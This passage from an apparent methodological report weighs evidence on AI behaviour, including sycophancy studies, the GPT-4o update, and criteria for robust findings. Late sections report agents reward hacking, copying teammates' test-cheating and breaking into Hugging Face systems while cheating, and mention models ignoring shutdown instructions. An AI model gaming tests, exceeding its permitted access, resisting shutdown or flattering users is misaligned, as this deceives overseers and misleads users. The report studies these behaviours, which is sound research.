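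Nine out of thirteen doesn't measure how reliable the paper is, because some predictions were much easier than others. Several only required a weak relationship to stay weak. The held-out data also came from the same collection of tests as the development data, so a badly designed test would affect both equally. Held-out data works only once, because it would have become part of the development data if Blandfort and Pawar had changed their methods after seeing the results and tried again.

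### Blind grading, borrowed tests and other researchers

Blind grading is one of the easiest safeguards, because a language model used as a grader has no information about which arm a reply came from unless the prompt or the reply reveals it. The investigator could remove the user's messages and leave the hypothesis out of the grader's instructions. A reply that begins "I understand your frustration" would still reveal that the user was angry. She could cut such phrases, but might also remove evidence of whether the reply is evasive.

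She also needs to be blind herself when adjusting the grader. She can mix replies from both arms, label them without knowing which arm each came from, and adjust the grader to match her labels. She then has to freeze the grader and check its accuracy in each arm on new replies. This would have prevented her from adding examples for angry users and exceptions for calm ones.

Blind grading cannot correct a test that already contains the expected answer. Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Coherence* that people who write their own prompts can build in their own idea of what they are measuring and then find it in the results. To avoid this, they used an existing questionnaire about abortion stigma, with its wording and scoring already fixed. Five language models filled it in for 627 invented people whose backgrounds matched those of the women in the original study.

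Most of the models gave their highest scores to worries about other people's judgement, which the women in the original study had scored lowest. The researchers could make this comparison because someone else had already tested the questionnaire on people. However, a borrowed questionnaire may not fit the new question, and one that measures stigma in people doesn't necessarily measure anything similar in a language model. The team draws conclusions only about the text that the models generated.

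In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. This is slow, and they may never agree on a fair test, but the dispute about scheming is a good candidate. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that a model that ignores a shutdown instruction may just be confused by conflicting instructions, as it might be if told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better. The two sides could write matched pairs of scenarios, one about shutdown and one about desserts, with equally strong conflicts. If models disobeyed equally often in both, conflicting instructions would be enough to explain the behaviour, but if they disobeyed more often in the shutdown scenarios, the difference would need another explanation.

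Independent replication brings in people who have less reason to want the original result. It takes more resources than the other safeguards, and finding anyone willing to do it can be difficult. Its value also depends on what the new team changes. Running the original code again can reveal a mistake in the reported numbers, but it will repeat any bias in the scenarios or grader. The researchers who questioned earlier work on self-preference made progress by adding a comparison that all the original papers lacked.

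### AI systems as analysts

Researchers increasingly use AI systems to read logs, suggest experiments and interpret results. Blandfort and Pawar used Claude Code for all three and to check the claims in their paper, but they made the decisions about design and statistics themselves. An AI analyst may look mainly for evidence that supports the hypothesis it starts with, even though it has no career to protect.

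*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game from a 1960 study by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increased. Many people guessed something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and then tried only examples that fitted their guess. Only six got the rule right on their first attempt. They proposed 1.79 sets that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

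Jhaveri and colleagues gave similar puzzles to eight language models, three of which played both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each of these 11 versions played 80 games of up to 45 turns. Their success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and versions that tried more counterexamples generally did better.

The researchers then tried two prompts that encourage people to consider alternatives. One told the model to propose a set opposite to its last one in some respect. The other asked it to work out two rules at once, one for the sets that fitted and one for those that didn't. The paper reports that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but its detailed results show that these averages cover only the six versions that used step-by-step reasoning. For the other five, the first prompt raised average success from 19% to 25%, while the second lowered it to 13%.

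Looking for examples that fit a guess can be useful, because such an example can prove the guess wrong if the true rule is narrower. Success in the game also depends on more than avoiding confirmation bias. Step-by-step reasoning made the three Qwen models much more successful, even though they then tried fewer counterexamples relative to examples that fitted. All the models in the study are now at least a year old, and a number puzzle is much simpler than a research project, so the results are best read as a reason to check newer AI analysts for this bias.

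The investigator could easily run such a check by giving an AI analyst the assistant's replies, without the users' messages, and telling it which ones went to angry users. She could then give a fresh copy the same replies with the labels swapped. If both copies conclude that the model hides its mistakes from angry users, they are following her hypothesis rather than the data. This is the same idea as showing students one pig video under two descriptions.

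AI analysts can also make the problem of multiple analyses much worse, because they can try 12 versions of an analysis with almost no effort. But they can log every version they try. If researchers publish that log, readers can see whether the reported result was typical or the only one that worked.

### Companies that study their own models

Much of the best evidence about AI behaviour comes from the companies that sell the models, and education research suggests that this is a reason for caution. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, found that effects of school programmes were substantially larger on average when a programme's developer had carried out or paid for the evaluation. According to the summary in *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), the difference was not simply because the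 developers' programmes were better.

The direction of any bias is less obvious in AI research. A company may want its models to look safe, but its safety researchers may hope to find a striking new danger. Summerfield and colleagues warn that people worried about AI can read too much into signs of misbehaviour. A company's study could therefore understate one problem and exaggerate another.

Anthropic and OpenAI recently gave outside evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce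 and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

This should make it harder for a company to leave out an inconvenient result, and the evaluators can examine records that other outsiders never see. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, whereas these evaluators depend on the companies for access and might be reluctant to risk losing it. An agreed scope can exclude the most important question. If METR uses the same methods at both companies, any mistake in those methods could affect both sets of findings.

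Access also doesn't make an evaluation independent if the evaluators rely on the company's own scenarios and graders. They would provide a stronger check by writing some scenarios the company has never seen and asking its researchers to seal their predictions of the results before anyone runs the scenarios.

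## What to do when sources disagree: the case of sycophancy

In spring 2026, two large studies gave very different impressions of how often chatbots tell users what they want to hear. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for advice about their own lives, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from several companies and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and sided with the user in 51% of disputes where a crowd of human readers had blamed the user.

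Much of the gap has simpler explanations than Claude being unusually honest or Anthropic grading its own product too kindly, though either could be true.

### Six questions in order

When two sources disagree, it helps to ask:

1. Did they measure the same construct?
2. Did they compare it with the same baseline, and divide by the same total?
3. Did the prompts come from the same population?
4. Did they test the same model, in the same product, at about the same time?
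5. Did they use the same grader?
6. If none of this accounts for the gap, does the behaviour itself differ?

The questions are ordered roughly by how much work they take to answer. Reading the definitions and methods is usually enough for the first four. The fifth often requires rerunning a grader, and the sixth may require a new experiment. The construct also comes first because a better grader cannot reconcile two sources that counted different things.

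Any two studies will differ in some way, but a difference in method explains their disagreement only if it would shift the results in the observed direction and could plausibly shift them far enough to produce the gap.

### What the 49% measures

Anthropic's grader flagged replies that avoided disagreement, backed down when challenged, praised ideas more than they deserved or held back frank advice. For example, Claude should not agree that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. Cheng and colleagues instead counted replies that explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. Approval is often correct, as when someone with chest pain asks whether to see a doctor. A model could therefore approve of most users' actions but rarely be sycophantic in Anthropic's sense.

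The baselines differ too. Anthropic reported how often Claude was sycophantic, without a human comparison. The 49% is the difference between models and people in percentage points, although "49% more often" sounds like a relative increase. On general advice questions, people approved of the user's action 39% of the time and the models 87% on average, a difference of 48 points, so the models approved more than twice as often. In the Reddit disputes, the difference was 51 points, from 0% to 51%, and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. Stanford (2026) explains in its news summary that the 49% is an average over the advice questions and the Reddit disputes. The Decoder, a technology news site, correctly gives the difference on advice questions as 38 to 55 percentage points.

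Even the 87% leaves out most of what the models wrote. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o sorted replies into explicit approval, explicit disapproval, implicit approval and neutral. The main result uses only the two explicit categories, which excludes 57–86% of each model's replies to the advice questions and 68% of the human ones. The counts in the appendix make it possible to calculate the rates both ways:

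| Advice questions | People | Average of 11 models | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval, as a share of explicit verdicts | 39% | 87% | 79% |
| Explicit approval, as a share of all replies | 12% | 25% | 18% |
| Explicit disapproval, as a share of all replies | 19% | 3% | 5% |

The gap between models and people is 48 points by the first measure and about 13 by the second. Models still approve about twice as often as people do, but the larger difference is that they hardly ever tell the user outright that an action was wrong. The last two rows are less reliable than the first, because human annotators agreed on only 49% of cases when they used all four categories, compared with 84% when they used only explicit approval and explicit disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out the other two categories for this reason.

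For Claude, the comparison with Anthropic's study depends on which total is used to calculate the rate. A rate of 79% seems incompatible with the study's 9%, but a rate of 18% does not, especially since some of the approval was deserved.

### Prompts, models and graders

The Reddit disputes come from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the verdict went against the writer, so the human rate of 0% results from how they selected the posts. Anthropic took a random sample of conversations, and some of those users were presumably in the right.

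This selection could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose users are in the wrong in half of all relationship conversations, and Claude sides with them in half of those. Claude would then wrongly side with the user in 25% of all relationship conversations and 50% of those where the user is at fault. These percentages are close to the two published figures, though nobody has measured how often people who ask Claude for relationship advice are in the wrong.

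The overall rate of sycophancy also depends on the mix of topics. Relationships made up only 12% of Anthropic's guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, out of 0.09). If half of the conversations had been about relationships, the overall rate would have been about 16% with no change in Claude's behaviour. The 25% rate for relationship conversations is therefore a fairer comparison with the Reddit disputes than the overall rate of 9%.

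Smaller disagreements can arise because studies test different models. *ELEPHANT* (2025), from an overlapping team, also used posts from the forum and found that eight models wrongly cleared the writer in 42% of cases on average, compared with 51% for the 11 models. Rates for individual models in *ELEPHANT* ranged from 18% to 65%, so a different selection of models could easily move the average by nine points.

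The only Claude model in the 11-model study was Sonnet 3.7, which the team tested between March and August 2025. Anthropic's conversations date from March and April 2026, when newer models were in use. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on invented relationship conversations and found it about half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. That comparison used conversations in which earlier Claude models had already been sycophantic, so its rates are not comparable with the 25%. Still, it suggests that sycophancy could change considerably in a year.

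The product through which people use a model can affect sycophancy as much as the model itself. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models the same Reddit disputes through programming interfaces and through public websites. They counted four kinds of behaviour: validating the user's view, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing, and clearing both parties when each told their own side. The table shows the combined rates.

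| Model | Programming interface | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Claude has the lowest rate of the four through the programming interface but the third lowest on the website. A claim about which company's model is least sycophantic therefore needs to specify the product. It also needs to specify the behaviour, because DeepSeek cleared both sides of a dispute in 82.3% of cases through the interface and 43.0% on its website, but softened criticism slightly more on the website.

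Correcting for how each group accessed Claude would probably widen the gap between Anthropic's findings and those of Cheng's team. Cheng's team used a tool for developers, while Anthropic studied the consumer product, where Klem and Peters found more sycophancy.

Klem and Peters's 63.8% is also more comparable to Anthropic's 25%, because it comes from a recent Claude model in the consumer product. Most of the difference must therefore come from the definition, the prompts and the grader rather than the model or product. The definition probably explains much of it, since some behaviour counted as sycophancy, such as validating someone's feelings or softening criticism, may just be tact.

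The grader is the hardest part to assess from outside. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade Claude, whereas both other teams used GPT-4o. Anthropic's staff checked a small number of grades on conversations that users had agreed to share, but the article gives no error rates, so readers cannot correct for the grader's mistakes. Anthropic could test how much the grading method matters by running its grader on the Reddit replies, which contain no private conversations, and running the other teams' grading instructions on its own logs. If Anthropic's grader flagged half as many Reddit replies as GPT-4o did, the grading method would account for much of the gap.

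The 9% and the 49% do not contradict each other. Anthropic's study covers only Claude and does not establish who was right. It therefore remains unclear how often Claude, in everyday use, sides with users who are in the wrong, and whether it does so less than other companies' models.

### Giving in under pressure

The sources agree more closely about what happens when users push back. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. This fits Parikh's scripted scenes, in which many models gave in to persistent users.

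Experiments with factual questions point to the same conclusion. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. This test, SycEval, measures how often a model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one. The finished models had rates of 43%, 46% and 68%. The models might have changed some of these answers if simply asked again, so a neutral follow-up question would have been a useful control.

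Anthropic suggests that pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. That is plausible, but the doubling in the field data could have other causes:

- Longer conversations give Claude more chances to be sycophantic. If each reply had an independent 3% chance, about 9% of conversations with three replies would contain a sycophantic one, and 17% of those with six.
- Users who push back may differ from other users. Someone who wants support for a one-sided story may both argue more and supply details that make agreement seem reasonable.
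- The grader considers whether Claude maintains its position when challenged. Claude can only fail in this way if a challenge occurs, so the definition creates part of the association.
- The published rates do not show which came first. Claude might have flattered the user early on, before any disagreement.

The topic is a less likely explanation than it first appears. Relationship conversations had more sycophancy and also more pushback (21%, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere). But if pushback had no effect on sycophancy within relationship conversations or within the rest, this difference in topics would produce sycophancy rates of only about 10% with pushback and 9% without. A finer division of topics might explain more.

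To measure the effect of pushback, Anthropic could take conversations up to Claude's first piece of advice and randomly add either an objection or a neutral message of the same length. It could then grade only Claude's next reply. This would keep the topic, the user's story and the number of replies the same, and the order of events would be known.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14 models, is partly such an experiment. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages from invented users who varied in how open they seemed to disagreement. The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from the least open users and 14.0% of those from the most open. The researchers balanced the messages by subject and by the tactic the user tried, so these are unlikely to explain the difference. But they did not write open and closed versions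 of the same claim, so the claims themselves might still have differed.

### Where sycophancy comes from

The same problem of definitions affects research on how models become sycophantic. A common explanation is preference tuning, a late stage of training in which developers reward the kinds of replies that people prefer. If people prefer flattery, the model learns to flatter. Yang's and Bhattacharjee's teams both question this explanation, but they use different measures.

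Yang and colleagues tested saved versions of the three small models from successive stages of training. The earliest version, the base model, has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example replies, and preference tuning follows. The researchers used SycEval and two other benchmarks. The Perez benchmark counts how often a model agrees with a user's stated opinion, and ELEPHANT counts several kinds of social sycophancy. These are the average scores of the three models:

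| Benchmark | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Perez | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| ELEPHANT | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Training after the base model appears to make models less sycophantic on SycEval but more sycophantic on the other two benchmarks. Both results can be correct, because a model can become better at defending a correct calculation and also more likely to validate a user's feelings. Klem and Peters mention a similar disagreement about Gemini, which ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT.

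The apparent effect of instruction tuning also depends on which earlier stage it is compared with. One of the three models, SmolLM3, had an extra stage between base training and instruction tuning. Its SycEval score was only 24.5% after that stage, and instruction tuning then more than doubled it to 53.4%. Instruction tuning seems to have helped only if the final model is compared with the base model.

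Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because it raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. They also stress that instruction-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference tuning. This ratio can understate the effect of preference tuning. On the Perez benchmark, the Tülu 3 model went from 72.1% to 84.8% with instruction tuning and to 92.0% with preference tuning. Its score after instruction tuning was 92% of its final score, but preference tuning still produced 36% of the total increase.

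Instruction tuning may also pass on the effects of preference tuning in other models, because many of the example replies came from larger commercial models that had already been preference-tuned. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues approached the question from the other end, by examining the preferences themselves. They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, so their grader considers whether the user's claim deserves correction. It has a separate label for religious and value-based claims, which are not simply true or false. (If Anthropic had used this label, some of its 38% for spirituality might not have counted as sycophancy.)

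In three collections of human choices between replies, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, which is reasonable. For false moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users compare models on a public website, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where people in five countries compared replies. Whether people prefer sycophancy therefore depends on which collection is examined.

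The researchers also tried to induce sycophancy by training a small Llama model with a language model as the judge. They used 20 values, such as supportiveness, chosen because judges seemed likely to confuse them with agreement. Instructions that emphasised these values produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for instructions that emphasised their opposites. For 20 randomly chosen values, some differences went the other way. Giving finished models a short profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, an average increase of 7.0 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

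These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Preference data can slightly favour agreeable replies without preference tuning having a large or consistent effect on every benchmark. But neither study tests whether preference tuning increases *inappropriate* agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the human preferences, and Yang and colleagues mostly used benchmarks that count some reasonable agreement as sycophancy. Running Bhattacharjee's grader on Yang's saved models would test this directly.

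### Whether sycophantic advice changes decisions

Researchers also seem to disagree about the effects on users. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies made people more convinced they were right in a conflict and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the most realistic experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

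Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, because it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported the user's leaning. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings on average, which brought opposing choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together.

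The studies disagree mostly because they used different baselines. Cheng's team compared a model instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified with one instructed to treat it as unacceptable. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a normal chatbot with no chatbot. Flattering advice can leave people more stubborn than critical advice but less stubborn than no advice, because even a flattering chatbot may mention something they had overlooked.

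Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a more sycophantic chatbot, which is closer to the comparison Cheng's team made. It reduced how far people moved from their initial leanings, so both studies suggest that more sycophancy helps people hold on to what they already think. But the studies involved different decisions, and dividing money in an experiment is not much like deciding whether to apologise to a sister. Cheng's team also had no group that thought about the conflict without AI.

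### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to resolve a disagreement of this kind before releasing an update to GPT-4o, and chose wrongly. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, encourage their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April. By 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear, and the company began restoring the previous version the next day.

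Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good. So had an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the automated and A/B test results and released the model.

The first question in the list would have helped. None of OpenAI's release tests specifically measured sycophancy, and the A/B test measured whether users liked the model. People can like a model because it is more helpful or because it flatters them, so their approval was poor evidence against sycophancy. In Cheng's experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the model again. (Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the normal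 one, so there may be a limit to how much flattery people enjoy.)

The testers' doubts were vague, but they came from people who had used the model at length and judged its behaviour as a whole. OpenAI could have turned the doubts into a test within days, for example by giving both versions the same bad business plans and angry messages and comparing the replies without knowing which version produced them. Since then, it has added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it will block releases because of doubts like these, even when A/B tests look good.

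OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. This is a reason not to conclude from Yang's results that user feedback in general doesn't cause sycophancy. But OpenAI did not report a test that separated the effects of the changes.

### Faulty servers and slower programmers

Users were also right in the late summer of 2025, when many complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that ran the models. One fault sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% at its worst, after a routine change. Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The complaints were confusing because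 each fault produced different symptoms for different users, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The model had not changed, so the fourth question, about the same model in the same product, was the important one.

Users' impressions were much less reliable in METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

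METR compared this result with benchmarks and anecdotes, both of which suggested that AI was very useful for programming. Benchmarks usually let an AI system work alone and count a task as solved if the code passes automated tests. The programmers in the trial had to produce code that would also satisfy a reviewer, including on style and documentation. A model could therefore do well on benchmarks and still slow these programmers down. Anecdotes cover a wider range of people and tasks, but the trial gave a reason to distrust them as measures of time saved, because its participants thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

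The result also came from tests of early 2025 tools. In February 2026, METR reported newer data in which programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less. METR thought the true time savings were probably larger, because some programmers now refused to work without AI and others held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. The people and tasks that AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing, which made the trial less informative, and METR decided to change its design.

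## Criteria for calling a pattern robust

A pattern is robust if it persists when models, wording, graders, settings and investigators change. Few findings about AI behaviour have survived all of these changes, so anyone giving a verdict should say which ones the finding has survived. The table lists eight criteria.

| Criterion | Test | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The sources measure the same construct | Apply each source's definition to the same 50 replies | One source counts all approval of the user, another only undeserved approval |
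| 2. Direction and rough size agree | Choose a margin beforehand, such as a factor of two, and compare rates with the same unit and baseline | One source finds a rate of 2% and another 35% |
| 3. The effect survives new wordings, graders, models and releases | Change one of these at a time, with several versions of each | The effect appears with only one of three wordings |
| 4. Controls that should show nothing do show nothing | Remove the supposed cause, or make the behaviour impossible | A neutral sentence produces most of the effect |
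| 5. The sources do not share a likely fault | For each source, list what could produce the result without the pattern, and look for overlaps | The same grader labelled everything |
| 6. Someone predicted the pattern in advance | Seal a prediction that says which result would refute it | The pattern appears only in the data that suggested it |
| 7. The pattern varies with its supposed cause | Apply the cause at several strengths | A stronger threat makes no difference |
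| 8. Someone without a stake has reproduced it | Have a new team write new scenarios | Only the model's developer has seen it |

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, show how to test the grader for criterion 3. They used three methods to detect cheating on programming tasks: hidden tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited test files. They then compared the methods with each other and with human review. For criterion 8, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes how researchers outside Anthropic used open models to repeat an Anthropic experiment. They did so because, without access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments, they could not tell whether the original result applied to other models.

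Criteria 1 and 5 come first because agreement between sources is weak evidence if they counted different things or share a fault. Which of the other criteria matter depends on the claim.

| Claim | Criteria it needs | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour has occurred | 1 | One verified case, with a full record that rules out ordinary explanations |
| The model is able to do it | 1 and 4 | Repeated success that chance or a hint cannot explain |
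| The model tends to do it | 1 to 5, and ideally 6 and 8 | Many varied scenarios with matched controls and no instruction to misbehave |
| It occurs in a certain share of real use | 1, 2 and 5 | Representative field data and a grader with known error rates |
| Something in particular causes it | 1, 4, 5 and 7 | An experiment that changes only the supposed cause |

### How other fields grade evidence

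In 1965 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine considerations for judging whether an association, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, is causal. They were strength, consistency, specificity, timing, a gradient (more disease with more exposure), plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experiment and analogy. Several resemble the criteria above, but Hill was writing about questions that often could not be tested by experiment. Experiments on language models are easy to run, so experimental evidence should count for more. Plausibility should count for less, because people can easily think of a reason why a model might protect itself or flatter someone.

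The GRADE system in medicine rates a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers lower the rating if results conflict, are imprecise, come from selective publication or bear only indirectly on the question. Indirectness is a common problem in AI research, where the main evidence about how an office assistant behaves may come from a fictional blackmail scenario. GRADE normally starts randomised trials at "high" and observational studies at "low". This ordering suits questions about causes but not prevalence, for which a random sample of conversations is better evidence than an experiment.

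Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith argued in *Nature* in 2018 that repeating a study is not enough, because the repetition can share its flaws. They wanted researchers to approach each question with several methods whose weaknesses are unrelated. Criterion 5 is based on this reasoning, which does not establish how many methods are enough.

Interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, has a more detailed proposal. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* describes five tiers for claims about which parts of a model produce a behaviour:

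1. Proposed: someone has stated a testable claim and measured something.
2. Causally suggestive: disabling the parts changes the behaviour.
3. Mechanistically supported: the parts can also produce the behaviour largely by themselves, and disabling them affects other behaviours much less.
4. Triangulated: methods with different assumptions identify the same parts.
5. Validated (within scope): researchers can explain what every part does and have confirmed a new numerical prediction.

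Two further verdicts are "underdetermined", for a claim with equally good rivals, and "disconfirmed", for a claim that the evidence contradicts. A new test can also lower a claim's verdict. For example, one group of components in GPT-2 seemed to account for most of the model's ability to identify the recipient in a sentence when researchers replaced the rest of the model's activity with average values. When they used values from other sentences instead, the group's score fell below 0.50, where 1 is the full model's performance.

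The weakest kind of evidence sets the tier, so a claim with unreliable measurements stays at "proposed" however good its experiments are. Behavioural research could usefully adopt this rule. The ladder of tiers fits less well, because findings about prevalence and findings about causes don't rank above or below each other. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* also has a useful rule for criterion 5, under which a triangulated claim loses its status if the methods turn out to share a hidden assumption. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a shorter sequence of a blind prediction on new models (criterion 6), an intervention at several strengths (criterion 7) and a test under new conditions (criterion 3).

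### How many test conditions are enough

None of these schemes says how many wordings or scenarios a study needs. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, offer a way to estimate this. Imagine repeating a study twice, each time with n new conditions chosen at random. They define external validity as the probability that the two sets of results are close enough:

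external validity = P(distance between the two sets of results ≤ ε)

Researchers choose the tolerance ε and a target such as 95%, then look for the smallest n that reaches that target. They also choose a kernel, a function that scores how similar two results are for the question at hand.

In the paper's introductory example, three language models have to find the one move that gives checkmate in a chess position. For each position, the models that find it share first place and the others share second. A researcher checking whether a particular model always gets the same rank would use a kernel that compares only that model's rank. To check whether the best models are always the same, the researcher would use one that compares only the models in first place. The same set of positions may be large enough to answer one question but not the other.

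Suppose only two models compete and exactly one of them solves each position. The kernel scores two results as 1 if the same model won and 0 if not. The distance between two repetitions is √2 times the difference in the share of positions that the first model won. With one of the paper's tolerances (ε = √0.1, or about 0.32), the two shares must be within about 22 percentage points of each other. If the models are evenly matched, each repetition needs about 38 positions to reach 95%. If one model wins 90% of the time, about 14 are enough.

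Researchers don't know in advance how much results will vary, so they start with a small pilot, say ten conditions. They resample its results to see how far apart two small studies tend to be, and extrapolate using an approximate rule:

n ≈ (c / ε)²

Researchers estimate the constant c from the pilot. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of conditions needed. If the estimated number is larger than the number already tested, they run ten more conditions and estimate again. In a simulation using results on methods for preparing categorical data for machine learning, this procedure stopped after 20 experiments and estimated that 13 were enough. Later estimates with more data gave 12.

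Matteucci and Neumann also applied the method to a public benchmark, using results for 45 language models. They asked whether findings such as the models' ranking would repeat on other subtasks of the same task. For some tasks, almost any number of subtasks gave a validity close to 1, because most models failed most subtasks and tied. Those rankings were repeatable but barely distinguished the models. The results of a grader that always answers "yes" would also be perfectly repeatable. The method therefore helps with criterion 3 but not with criterion 5, and it covers only conditions like those in the pool the researchers sampled.

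### Over-validation and disobedience

The claim that chatbots validate users too much has trouble meeting criterion 1 because studies of sycophancy use conflicting definitions. A narrower claim is more robust: when people ask for advice or describe a dispute, chatbots side with them more often than human readers do. Cheng's team and *ELEPHANT* both found this in models from several companies. However, the two studies share some authors, and both used posts from the same Reddit forum. A stronger test would use disputes from elsewhere, a different grader, and some cases in which the user was right.

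Agents sometimes act against instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat. A misunderstanding cannot explain all of this, because the agents often recognised that attacking real companies was not part of their task (Axios, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026).

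The behaviour can also persist when the prompt's wording changes. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces results from a 2025 METR test in which 80% of runs involved cheating. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the figure at 80%, and asking for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95%. But some newer models follow such instructions consistently, as the next study shows, so "AI agents disobey" is too broad a claim. The Hugging Face attack also doesn't indicate how often agents disobey in ordinary work, because OpenAI had turned off some monitoring for those tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

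### Agents that copy one another's cheating

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents cheat more after seeing another agent cheat. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions banned code written for specific test inputs, and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents typically cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

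Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Code that passed the tests appeared in the record as "accepted". In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated.

Vaid describes this as cheating that emerges spontaneously in teams, but in a follow-up experiment agents also cheated when working alone. The team instructions had included a sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

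In the later rounds, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Seeing a cheat may not explain all of this difference, because a problem that tempted one agent to cheat would probably tempt its teammates too. Vaid therefore planted the records in later experiments and used the same problems in every condition. The table shows the percentage of agents who cheated in one of these experiments.

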